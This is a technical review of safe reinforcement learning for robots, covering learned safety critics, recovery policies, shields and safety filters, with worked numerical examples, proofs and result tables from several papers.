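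Another baseline was CARL, which Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) designed for the same problem in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. CARL builds caution into its planner instead of using a separate protective module. The planner simulates possible action sequences with several networks trained across environments, and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes from each sequence's expected reward. In Zhang and colleagues' test with a disabled half-cheetah, this planner reached a reward of about 1,400 within ten episodes, compared with nearly 1,200 without the penalty, and had the fewest catastrophes. In Luo and colleagues' tests, CARL did best in Navigation 1 but made little progress with the half-cheetah and the ant. It mostly satisfied the constraints in those two tasks, which is expected of robots that hardly run.

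Later work combines meta-learning and safety in other ways. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training the task policy itself with MAML and a cost penalty did not make it adapt both safely and successfully. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) trains a safety value function for unseen tasks, but uses it to constrain the policy's learning rather than to replace its actions.

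### What updating the critic buys

MESA keeps safety separate from the task but doesn't freeze it. The strongest reason for this is the critic's dependence on the policy. Suppose every step along the edge of the platform carries a 5% chance of slipping over, γ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.1. During pre-training, the policy took one such step at a time and then moved inwards, so the critic's estimate is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The new target lies further along the edge, and the new policy keeps going. The true discounted risk q of this behaviour satisfies

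$$q = 0.8\,(0.05 + 0.95\,q), \qquad q \approx 0.17$$

A frozen critic would rate every step at 0.04 and allow it, and after a hundred steps the robot would almost certainly have fallen. An updated critic's estimate would rise above the threshold and call in the recovery policy. SEVI's uncertainty estimate would probably not help, because the critic has plenty of data on this step, and the change is in the behaviour that follows it.

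Updating can also make a module more permissive. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) found that critics trained on recorded data assign high costs to unfamiliar actions, which keeps the policy in familiar regions even when there is more reward elsewhere. The paper proposes realigning the critics before fine-tuning starts, using only the recorded data.

A critic of this kind needs some updating if the robot's body changes, for example when a joint fails. Its estimates are based on what actions do in the old body, and nothing in its input shows that the joint has failed.

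### What a guard can learn from the policy it guards

The same update can later reverse its own correction. In the slippery-edge example, suppose the critic's estimate has risen to 0.17 and the recovery policy now pulls the robot inwards after every step along the edge. The a′ in the Bellman equation is then a retreat, so the estimate falls back towards 0.04. Once it is below the threshold, the module lets the task policy continue, and the risk rises again. The estimate would hover around the threshold, and the robot would keep taking slippery steps whenever the estimate fell below it. This case is simplified, but the problem follows directly from training a critic on behaviour that the critic controls.

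A module that prevents accidents also makes them rarer in its own training data, much as Lipton and colleagues' agents stopped encountering falls. In Navigation 1, the module starts with about 100 recorded steps, 15 of them violations, so a random batch of 256 contains about 38 violations. After 10,000 more steps without an accident, a batch contains 0.4 violations on average. Recovery RL has a larger store of recorded accidents, so their share of the data falls more slowly.

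Recording the wrong action can also corrupt a critic that is still learning, though not a frozen one. When the recovery policy replaces an action, the critic has to learn from the executed action, as it does in Recovery RL, but MESA's pseudocode records the proposed one. If a robot proposed stepping over an edge and was pulled back, MESA implemented as written would store the outward step as harmless, and the critic would gradually learn to allow it. The pseudocode is probably mistaken, since Luo and colleagues say they follow Recovery RL.

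Freezing the module after pre-training also simplifies the task policy's learning problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the task policy then learns in an environment with fixed dynamics, so the usual theory of reinforcement learning applies. While the module is still changing, the effect of a proposed action can change even within an episode.

### Evidence on freezing

When Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the block task, it did much worse without pre-training, while removing online updates hurt it far less. Most of the protection therefore came from what the module had learned beforehand, although the test favoured a frozen module because the environment's dynamics were the same in the recordings and in later use.

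The evidence from SQRL is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the critic keeps learning during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning pseudocode never updates the critic, but the paper also describes the safety layer as adapting alongside the policy. In one comparison with the four-legged robot, training the critic online led to much more reward during fine-tuning because the critic was less pessimistic, but that online training may have happened only during pre-training.

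In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) froze both the critic and the recovery policy while a robot arm improved its task policy. They kept the recovery policy fixed because there was too little failure data to train it. Their method had 43.6% fewer failure episodes in simulation and 73.1% fewer failures on a real arm than the same learning algorithm without protection.

Their critic avoids part of the slippery-edge problem. It is a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Before each step, it simulates the next few steps with the current task policy and adds up the predicted violations, so its estimate changes with the policy even though its parameters stay fixed. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a critic of the Recovery RL type, failure episodes rose by 92% in a ball game and by 14% to 32% in the other three simulated tasks. The smallest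 increase was well within the variation between runs.

This is still an easy case for a frozen module. The arm practised the same task before and after freezing, and the simulated failure data came from noisy versions of the policy that was later fine-tuned. A world model of the old body would also make wrong predictions for a new one.

Research on critics that estimate reward suggests that updating also has limits. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a critic trained on recorded data becomes misaligned as the policy changes, so they start again with a new one after a short warm-up. For a safety critic, that would mean no protection during the warm-up. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a critic pre-trained on 64 tasks initially did much better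 than a new one on unseen objects, but it lost that lead after one round of training and then fell behind. This may be because a network loses some of its ability to learn after long training. An early lead matters more for safety than for reward, since early accidents can't be undone, but further training may not make an old critic as accurate as a new one.

### Updating within limits

Some designs allow updates but restrict them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that narrows its bounds on unknown properties of the environment as data come in. Each update uses up part of a safety budget, which limits the total probability of a crash. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stay fixed and the safety guarantee still holds. When training spans many environments, each episode gets its own budget. These budgets add up, so one in a million per episode allows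 up to a 1% chance of a crash over 10,000 episodes.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) adjusts only the threshold at which a teacher policy intervenes in a simulated driver's lane changes. The threshold depends on the driver's recent safety record, so the driver gets more freedom as it becomes safer. If the record includes steps on which the teacher intervened, some of that freedom results from the teacher's driving.

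MESA updates its critic in two separate phases, so a designer could limit its adaptation simply by freezing the module after phase 2. Phase 2 adapts the critic to the new body using a fixed dataset, before the task policy has influenced anything. Phase 3 then trains it on data that the task policy helps to produce. Skipping the phase 3 updates would handle the disabled joint without training the module on data shaped by the task policy. Luo and colleagues don't report such a test, and every method with a Recovery RL critic in their comparison kept updating it, so their results don't show how much of MESA's safety depends on phase 3.

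## Frozen modules that infer the new task's dangers from experience

Later training can't make a frozen critic less cautious, but the critic gives the same estimate in the same state no matter what has changed since it was trained. One solution is to give the frozen module the robot's recent history as well as the current state. Its output can then change as evidence about the task comes in, while its weights stay the same.

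Suppose the robot on the platform tries to move 4 cm sideways several times and travels 6 cm each time. Its current position and distance readings don't show that the floor is slippery, but the module can infer this from the history without any training. It can divide the distance travelled by the intended distance, get 1.5, and block moves near the edge that would be safe on a dry floor.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this for more complicated motion, using a safety filter that predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the outputs of several neural networks. The networks stay frozen after pre-training, but the filter recalculates the weights of the sum from recent steps by least squares. It rejects an action if the predicted next state is too close to an obstacle, and it widens its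 safety margin when recent predictions have been inaccurate.

The tests used values of gravity, friction, mass and two other properties outside the training range, and more obstacles than in training. Combined with a safety term in the policy's training, the filter balanced reward and violations better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden properties. However, each method had only three training runs, and the filter had to infer only how the robot moved, not where the obstacles were.

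### A policy that adapts without new weights

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* deals with dangers that the agent can't sense. In the simplest test, the agent moves on a small grid (for example, 9 × 9 cells with 25 obstacles) and perceives only its own position. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The agent gets many episodes on the same grid, so it can learn from the obstacles it has already hit.

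The agent, SCARED, is a network trained on many such grids. Its input includes the states, actions, rewards and costs of earlier episodes, and its behaviour on a new grid improves as this record grows. This approach is called in-context reinforcement learning. The agent's weights are frozen, so it adapts only through its context, unlike the task policies in the earlier sections, which adapted through weight updates.

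SCARED also receives a cost budget for each episode, and its training penalises episodes that exceed the budget. But it does not check individual actions against the remaining budget as it acts. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a frozen protective module that makes this check. The researchers call the module a shield, although it relies on learned estimates rather than a formal specification.

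### From a history to an action

At each step, the shield and the policy choose an action together:

1. A context encoder turns the history and the current state into a list of numbers, z.
2. The policy supplies candidate actions. On the grid these are all the available actions, and in continuous tasks they are eight random draws from the policy.
3. Four cost critics each estimate the total cost of the rest of the episode after each candidate. The shield uses the highest of the four estimates, which makes it less likely to underestimate a danger.
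4. The shield subtracts this estimate from the remaining budget B to get the candidate's margin, M.
5. It makes candidates with a negative margin less probable and then draws one at random.

In symbols, with Q̂ᵢ for the estimate of critic i and π for the policy's probabilities,

$$M(a) = B - \max_i \hat Q_i(z,a), \qquad p(a) \propto \pi(a \mid z)\; e^{-\max(0,\,-M(a))}$$

For continuous actions, the formula leaves out π, because the random draws already reflect the policy's preferences.

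Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the policy assigns each of two actions a probability of 0.5. Their predicted costs are 1 and 3, so their margins are 1 and −1. The first action keeps its weight of 0.5, and the second action's weight drops to 0.5 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.18. Dividing both weights by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

The exponential is never zero, so this soft rule can still choose an over-budget action, and often will if the policy strongly prefers it. If the policy had given the second action a probability of 0.9, the shield would choose it 77% of the time. A hard version of the shield removes every candidate with a negative margin. If none remains, it takes the original candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The researchers made the soft version the default because a small error in a critic can push an action across a hard threshold. The two versions performed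 similarly on most tasks.

The remaining budget matters as much as the predicted cost. Both actions in the example would fit within a budget of 10, so the shield would leave their probabilities at 0.5. A simpler rule that always favours lower costs, with weights of e⁻¹ and e⁻³, would still choose the first action 88% of the time. On the grid, the simpler rule earned an average return of 0.63, while the budget-based rule earned 0.77 at a slightly lower cost. Neither rule was better at every penalty strength tested.

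In the experiments, the shield was more lenient than the formula because it multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. In the example, a factor of 1.5 would raise the budget from 2 to 3, so the second action would just fit and the shield would change nothing.

### How far the margin can shrink

The researchers prove a limit on how much of the margin one step can use up, without the multiplied budget:

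$$M_{\text{next}} \ge M(a) - \Delta - L\varepsilon$$

Here M_next is the margin of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost at the next step. The Bellman error Δ is the amount by which the critics underestimated the sum of this step's cost and the lowest predicted cost afterwards. The other term involves a latent dynamics model, a network that predicts the next z. This model helps train the encoder but is not used to choose actions. Its prediction error is at most ε, and the Lipschitz constant L limits how much the predicted cost can change per unit of change in z.

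With a margin of 1.0, a Bellman error of 0.2, a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a prediction error of 0.1, the next margin is at least 1.0 − 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. So, by the critics' estimates, at least one candidate at the next step should fit the budget with 0.6 to spare.

The proof assumes that the prediction error never exceeds ε and that the predicted cost changes smoothly with z. It doesn't guarantee that the soft shield will choose the candidate that fits. The errors also add up over an episode, which can last up to 30 steps on the grid. If Δ + Lε were 0.4 on each of 30 steps and the starting margin were zero, the agent could exceed its budget by 12 even if it always took the lowest-cost candidate. The budgets tested on the grid were between 1 and 15, so errors of this size would make the bound nearly useless.

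### Five benchmarks

The researchers compared SCARED with and without the shield on 100 test tasks in each of five benchmarks. One benchmark was the grid, and in two others the simulated robots Point and Car had to find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. In all three, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the tests. In the other two benchmarks, a simulated ant and a simulated half-cheetah had to run at target speeds they had not practised, drawn from the same range as in training.

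The table gives the change relative to SCARED, averaged over a range of budgets. The last column shows how often the shield executed an action that was over budget even by its lenient standard.

| Benchmark | Total return | Average cost per episode | Over-budget choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | +54.4% | −44.1% | 1.6% |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% | 1.3% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% | 2.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% | 4.5% |
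| Half-cheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% | 25.8% |

In the main comparison on the grid, the average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90, and the cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. The ant's return rose from 248 to 324, while its cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34.

With the shield, Point had higher costs than SCARED at first, but its costs were 25% lower from the third episode onwards. Car's costs were also higher at first, then 20% lower from the second episode onwards. The early episodes probably cancelled out most of this gain, since the overall reductions were 2.1% for Point and 1.0% for Car.

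The half-cheetah became much more cautious. In about a fifth of its decisions, no candidate fitted the budget even though some budget remained, and drawing more candidates hardly helped. The researchers suggest that the latent dynamics model's prediction error, which was largest for this robot, made the shield more conservative. But that model doesn't choose actions, and its errors changed the predicted costs less here than in any other benchmark, although the cost units may not be comparable. It seems at least as likely that the critics overestimated the costs. The half-cheetah's actual average cost was only 0.35, with budgets of up to 5.

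Some of the improvement comes from the encoder's additional training. On the grid, an agent with this training but no shield had an average return of 0.81, compared with 0.63 for SCARED and 0.90 for the full method, so about two thirds of the gain in return didn't require the shield. But adding the shield reduced the average cost from 2.0 to 0.9.

With the shield, average costs mostly stayed within the budget, except when the budget was close to zero. The researchers explain that even a small error in a critic can then cause a violation. Hidden obstacles add a more basic difficulty, because an agent with a budget of zero isn't allowed the collision that would show it where an obstacle is. The budget is easier to meet than SCARED's original one, which applied to the expected cost of each episode separately. Here only the average over all episodes counts, so later episodes with low costs can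 make up for early ones with high costs.

The adaptation also broke down in longer runs. Point and Car had trained with histories of about 20 episodes. When they continued to 100 episodes, Point's return fell from 0.64 to 0.34 and its cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5, while Car's return fell from 0.91 to 0.05. The reason is unclear, because older steps dropped out of the network's input and it never received a longer history than in training.

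### A safety value that includes a belief

The encoder's output z doesn't state how likely the module considers each possible danger. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* develops a theory that makes this explicit. It combines the physical state x with a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible task. The pair is called the information state. The safety value of an action a is the probability that the agent will never commit a violation if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

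$$Q_{\text{safe}}(x,b,a) = g(x)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_{\text{safe}}(x',b',a')\Big]$$

where g(x) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it is a violation. The next state is x′, and b′ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken the new observation into account.

Suppose 10% of the training tasks had a slippery floor. Driving along the edge is harmless on a dry floor but always ends in a fall on a slippery one, so its safety value is 0.9 at the start. A short test move in the middle of the platform has a value of 1, because the robot can stay there afterwards.

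Suppose also that a test move slides too far 80% of the time on a slippery floor and 10% of the time on a dry one. If the robot doesn't slide, the probability of a slippery floor falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.02$$

and the safety value of driving along the edge rises to 0.98.

The switching rule can use the safety value to filter actions. If a proposed action has a safety value below 1 − δ, the agent instead executes the action of a safety actor, a second policy trained to maximise this value. With δ = 0.05, the filter would at first stop the robot from driving along the edge, then allow it after one successful test move.

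For training, the researchers add a discount γ, which has the same effect as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after each step. The discounted value is then the probability that no violation occurs before the episode ends. The safety critics in Recovery RL and MESA learn the same kind of estimate, but for the probability that a violation does occur. They also don't take the belief as an input, and they use the current policy instead of a safety actor to choose the next action.

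The second difference suits a frozen module because the estimate doesn't become outdated when the task policy changes. But it allows risk to build up. In the earlier example, the robot has a 5% chance of slipping over the edge at each step, but could retreat safely after any step. Without a discount, each step therefore has a safety value of 0.95, so a filter with δ = 0.05 allows any number of steps.

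The practical algorithm also simplifies the theory. An encoder network turns the history into a normal distribution over possible task descriptions, but the safety critic receives only one random sample from it, which doesn't show how uncertain the belief is. The critic's training update also uses the same sample for the current and next states, so it gives a test move no credit for the information the move provides.

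The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated half-cheetah in two environments, with three training runs per method. In one, the robot had to run forwards or backwards as fast as it could without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. There were 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, and all weights stayed fixed during testing.

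The new method had almost no violations in either environment, and its reward was competitive. PEARL, a meta-learning method that infers the task in a similar way but has no protection, had many violations. Giving PEARL a self-adjusting penalty for violations reduced them, but not to near zero.

However, these experiments hardly test whether the filter can infer a new task's dangers. Within each environment, only the reward changes between tasks, while the speed limit and the robot's body stay the same. Whether an action is safe therefore never depends on the task, so the filter did not need the belief as an input. Only the task policy needed it, to determine which way or how fast to run.

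### When the danger depends on the belief

Research on self-driving cars provides a better test. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computed a safety value for a simulated car approaching a person who might be a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider. The car updates the probability of each possibility as the person moves, and ignores either one while its probability is below 20%.

When the person's behaviour was consistent with this rule, the car's belief-based policy had no failures in 1,000 trials and took 4.73 seconds on average. An always-cautious policy, which prepared for both possibilities, was just as safe but took 6.27 seconds. When the person could also act in ways consistent only with a type whose probability was as low as 5%, the belief-based policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the always-cautious one still had no failures.

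*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tested a neural-network version of the belief-based filter in a more complex scene, with nine possible destinations for the person. The simulated person followed a policy trained to cause failures, which learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief uncertain. The filter still kept the car safe in 94.3% of trials, and the car completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that used only the physical state, the car stayed safe in 77.7% of trials and completed its task in 37.6%.

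Most of the remaining failures followed a wrong inference. In 475 of 20,000 further simulations, the person did something that the car's belief had ruled out. Of those 475, 338 (71%) ended in a failure, compared with 0.5% of the other simulations.

### Before the first evidence

At the start of a new task the history is empty, so the module's caution depends entirely on its training distribution. Suppose the floor had been slippery in 1% of the training tasks instead of 10%. Driving along the edge would then have a safety value of 0.99 at the start, and the filter would allow it immediately, so the robot might get no sign that the floor was slippery until it fell. If no training task had a slippery floor, Bayes' rule would keep the probability of one at zero whatever the robot observed.

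A larger share of slippery floors in training makes the module more careful at first but slower to permit useful actions. If 30% of training floors were slippery, the robot would need two successful test moves before it could drive along the edge.

The half-cheetah experiments avoid most of this problem because the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The tests with hidden obstacles don't avoid it, because obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and an agent with no history had little reason to expect them near the edges. This may have contributed to the high early costs of Point and Car. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" in their filter if its training data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

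One remedy is to use the module only in situations where its inference is likely to be reliable. Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starting situations to predict whether the person's behaviour would stay within what the car's belief allowed. If the classifier predicts that it won't, the car hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter, if one is available. This check rejected just under 5% of starting situations. Among 20,000 simulations that passed it, 107 failed, compared with 438 without the check. The inference had still gone wrong in 101 of those 107. The classifier learned from the same simulator as the filter, so it may miss behaviour that the simulator doesn't include.

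## How the task policy learns behind a fixed module

When a protective module changes an action, the task policy gets the reward for an action it didn't propose. Suppose the robot near the drop draws its sideways proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02. It proposes 0.06, the module executes −0.1 instead, and the robot rolls back from the edge and receives its reward. It isn't obvious whether the learning algorithm should then adjust the probability of the proposed action or the executed one.

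The executed action earned the reward, but it is a poor choice for the update because the policy gradient formula assumes that the policy drew the action itself. Here the executed action, −0.1, is eight standard deviations from the mean, so this policy would practically never draw it. PPO compares an action's probability under the new and old policies, and it usually stops encouraging a change once the two differ by more than 20%. Moving the mean by just 0.001 towards −0.1 raises the probability of −0.1 by almost 50%, while it changes the probability of an ordinary proposal of 0.08 by about 5%. Corrected actions would therefore hit PPO's limit before the policy had learned anything from them.

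### The module as part of the environment

The solution is to give the credit to the proposal and regard the module as part of the environment. Write φ(x, a) for the action that the module executes when the policy proposes a in state x. The policy then learns in an environment with these transition probabilities and rewards:

$$P_\phi(x' \mid x,a) = P(x' \mid x,\phi(x,a)), \qquad r_\phi(x,a) = r(x,\phi(x,a))$$

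This is the filtered decision process, in which rolling backwards is the effect of proposing 0.06. The policy drew 0.06 from its own distribution, so the usual formulas apply without modification.

The instinct methods fit this description. In Grbic and Risi's method, the task policy samples its proposed action before blending, so PPO can compute probabilities from the proposals and rewards from the results of the blended actions.

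The module's response must depend only on the current state and the proposal. A module that also uses the agent's history, such as the in-context shield, meets this requirement only if the history counts as part of the state. For a policy without access to that history, the same proposal in the same state would have different effects at different times.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not make the final policy worse, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The theorem requires three definitions.

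The maximal safe set, Ω\*, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It excludes both failures and states from which failure has become unavoidable. If a robot is driving towards the drop at 0.3 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 4.5 cm to stop. If it is 3 cm from the edge at that speed, its state is outside Ω\*.

An action is safe in state x if every next state that could result from it is in Ω\*. The set of these actions is A_safe(x).

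A safety filter φ is perfect if it satisfies two conditions in every state of Ω\*:

- Whatever the policy proposes, the filter executes an action in A_safe(x).
- If the proposal is already in A_safe(x), the filter executes it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves Ω\* during training, however bad its policy is. The filtered environment is itself an ordinary environment of this kind, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge in such environments also converges in the filtered one. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

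The last claim follows from comparing V\*_φ, the best achievable value in the filtered process, with V\*_safe, the best value among policies that take only safe actions in the original environment.

1. Every policy in the filtered process executes only safe actions, so what it does is something a safe policy could do. Therefore V\*_φ ≤ V\*_safe.
2. Every safe policy also works as a task policy in the filtered process, where the filter passes its actions unchanged. Therefore V\*_φ ≥ V\*_safe.

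The two values must be equal. The same reasoning applies to nearly optimal policies, so a policy within 0.1 of the best value in the filtered process is also within 0.1 of the best safe value.

Oh and colleagues wrote the proof with the Bellman equation for the best value,

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,\phi(x,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x')\big] \Big\}$$

As a ranges over all proposals, φ(x, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions, so this is also the equation for the best safe policy. It has only one solution because γ is below 1.

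The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best policy that never fails, which may earn much less reward than a reckless one. Its definition of safety is also very strict. If each step on the platform carried a one-in-a-million risk of sliding all the way to the drop, no action would be safe, Ω\* would be empty and the theorem wouldn't apply. The convergence guarantee carries over only from learning methods that already have one, such as Q-learning with a table of values, and methods that use large neural networks usually don't.

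### A simulated car with two filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to the Safety Gym tasks that Grbic and Risi used. In the Goal task, a car has to reach a fixed goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall.

They first trained a fallback policy and a safety value function for two million steps, then built two filters from them. The value-based filter uses the learned value to decide whether to allow a proposal. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the proposal if the car nearly stops without a violation. A stationary car stays safe indefinitely, so the check is conclusive as long as the simulation is accurate. The environment in these experiments was itself a simulation, but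 a real car would need a model of its own physics.

The task policies learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of each action. The comparison methods were CPO and SAC without a filter, where an episode ended at the first violation. Each method had five training runs per task, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

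No run with the rollout-based filter had any violations. The value-based filter allowed some because its estimates contain errors, but fewer than either comparison method. On Goal, both filtered policies reached about the same return as plain SAC. CPO's return was much lower at that point and caught up only with more training. On Circle, the policy behind the rollout-based filter reached a clearly higher return than all the others and learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving near the wall causes many accidents, so a filter that prevents them leaves more useful experience to learn from.

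The violation counts match the theorem well, but the returns are weaker evidence for it. Nobody computed the best safe return for these tasks, so matching SAC doesn't show that the filtered policies reached it. CPO also had a smaller network, with 64 neurons per layer against 256, although the paper describes model capacity as identical. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout-based filter rejects a safe proposal whenever the learned fallback policy can't stop the car afterwards, even if a better policy could.

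### The price of over-caution

A filter that wrongly rejects safe actions breaks the second condition, and the policy earns less reward as a result. Suppose the robot loses one point per step, and the shortest safe route to its target runs along the edge and takes 5 steps. The filter keeps too wide a margin and blocks part of this route. The best route it allows takes 9 steps.

The policy still converges to the best behaviour that the filter allows, but this scores −9, while the best safe policy scores −5. More training can't recover the difference. A designer might not notice the loss, because the learning curve levels off normally and the robot eventually stops proposing the blocked steps.

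The same filter doesn't reduce performance if the target is in the middle of the platform. The loss therefore depends on both the filter and the task, and a filter that works well on the pre-training task may still reduce performance substantially on the next one. In their tests, Oh and colleagues chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which requires knowing the task in advance.

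In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward a policy loses by learning behind a filter, using a problem with a known solution. A point on a line must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but its reward is highest at a distance of 2, so the best safe policy brakes just in time and stays at the boundary. That policy scores −219.37. PPO behind an exact filter scored −219.40, closely matching the theorem's prediction. Behind a simpler filter that ignored the limit on braking, PPO scored −241.39 with a cautious setting, a loss of 10%. With a less cautious setting it scored −187.46 but violated the safety constraint in every episode.

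A filter also has to be trained to be permissive. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed one regularisation term from the filter's training and still produced a good filter for a cart balancing a pole, but task performance was weaker. The paper attributes this to the filter being valid but restrictive. Grbic and Risi saw the same danger and tuned the instinct network's reward so that the policy could still adapt.

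### Is an instinct a perfect filter?

A blending instinct usually isn't a perfect filter, because it alters safe actions whenever the suppression signal is below 1. It may also execute unsafe actions, since its learned outputs can be wrong. But altering safe actions doesn't change the best value as long as some proposal leads to each safe action, because the Bellman equation depends only on which actions the module can execute.

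When the robot is 10 cm from the drop and the margin is 5 cm, its safe sideways moves range from −0.1 to 0.05, but the policy can propose anything from −0.1 to 0.1. If the instinct network outputs a suppression signal of 0.75 and an action of −0.1, the robot executes 0.75a − 0.025, where a is the policy's proposal. This changes every proposal except −0.1, but the executed moves cover exactly the safe range. The policy can therefore make any safe move once it has learned the new scale, on which it has to propose 0.033 to stand still.

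With a suppression signal of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the policy cannot make the safe moves from 0 to 0.05. With a signal of 0.8, its largest move is 0.06, which is inside the margin. A fixed blend must therefore be set precisely to prevent unsafe moves without also blocking safe ones. The 2021 instinct network has more freedom because it can vary its outputs with the proposal, but it must meet the same two conditions.

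### Proposals with identical results

Even a perfect filter can make learning harder through action aliasing, which Markgraf and colleagues described. Suppose projection caps actions at 0.5 and the best action is 0.3. A policy that proposes 0.9 should lower its proposal, but proposals of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are all executed as 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn from those rewards to go lower. Random exploration helps if the policy is close to the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy with a mean of 0.6 proposes an action below 0.5 about 16% of the time, but one with a mean of 0.9 does so only about once in 30,000 proposals.

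Actions with several components lose information in a similar way. On a flat boundary, all unsafe proposals along the same line perpendicular to the boundary lead to the same executed action. At a corner, all proposals within a wedge lead to the same executed action. A fixed blend with a suppression signal above 0 avoids this problem because different proposals always lead to different actions, although a small signal makes the difference between those actions hard to detect.

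### Filtering the environment or the policy

The filtered decision process treats the filter as part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues compared this with making the filter the last layer of the policy network, so that the executed action counts as the policy's own output. They proved that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. The individual updates are also the same for algorithms, such as A2C, that sample actions from a stochastic policy and estimate only the value of each state.

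The designs differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3. These algorithms improve the policy by following the gradient of a critic's value estimate.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates the policy's proposed actions. A perfect critic would give proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 the same value because the filter reduces both to the limit, so its slope there would be zero. A real critic is a smooth approximation and often has some slope beyond the limit, which can push the proposal back.

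If the filter is in the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and its slope at 0.5 correctly points towards 0.3. But the algorithm multiplies this slope by the filter's derivative, which is how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. Beyond the limit this derivative is exactly zero, so the slope never reaches the policy. An error in the critic can't help here either, and aliasing does more damage.

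The usual remedy is to penalise corrections by subtracting w(a − ã)² from the reward, where a is the proposed action, ã is the executed action and w is a weight. If w = 1 and the executed action is 0.5, a proposal of 0.9 loses 0.16 and one of 0.6 loses 0.01, so the lower proposal now scores better. When the filter is part of the policy, an earlier remedy adds the same squared distance directly to the policy's training loss, but this moves a proposal only as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues instead trained a second critic to predict all future penalties, which can also steer the policy away from states where it would need correction later.

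In theory, the penalty doesn't change the best achievable value when the filter is perfect, because a policy can propose the corrected action itself and get the same reward without the penalty. With exploration noise, however, a policy whose best action is on the boundary will propose actions beyond it half the time. It can avoid most of the penalty by aiming further inside the boundary, but if the penalty weight is large, this may lose more reward than the penalty gains.

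The tests covered a pendulum and a quadrotor that had to hold a position, a point robot that had to get around obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The table shows average returns with TD3 over seven training runs, where higher is better. The columns with a remedy use the best of four weights.

| Task | In environment | In environment, penalty | In policy | In policy, distance loss | In policy, penalty critic |
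|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. The remedies fixed most of this. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 20 for the point robot, but in statistical tests one of the two improved policy versions always did at least as well as the environment version with a penalty. Having the filter in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because the algorithm has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update.

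The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on every task except the point robot's. In that task, the shortest way around an obstacle passes close to it, so the best action is often on the boundary, where the distance loss already leads the policy.

With A2C, the effect of the penalty on corrections depended on the task. On the pendulum, it raised the average return from −177 to −25. On the point robot's task, no weight helped, and a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19 to −56. The number of corrections per episode also rose from 57 to 100, even though the penalty should discourage them. Perhaps the robot learned to stay pressed against an obstacle, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

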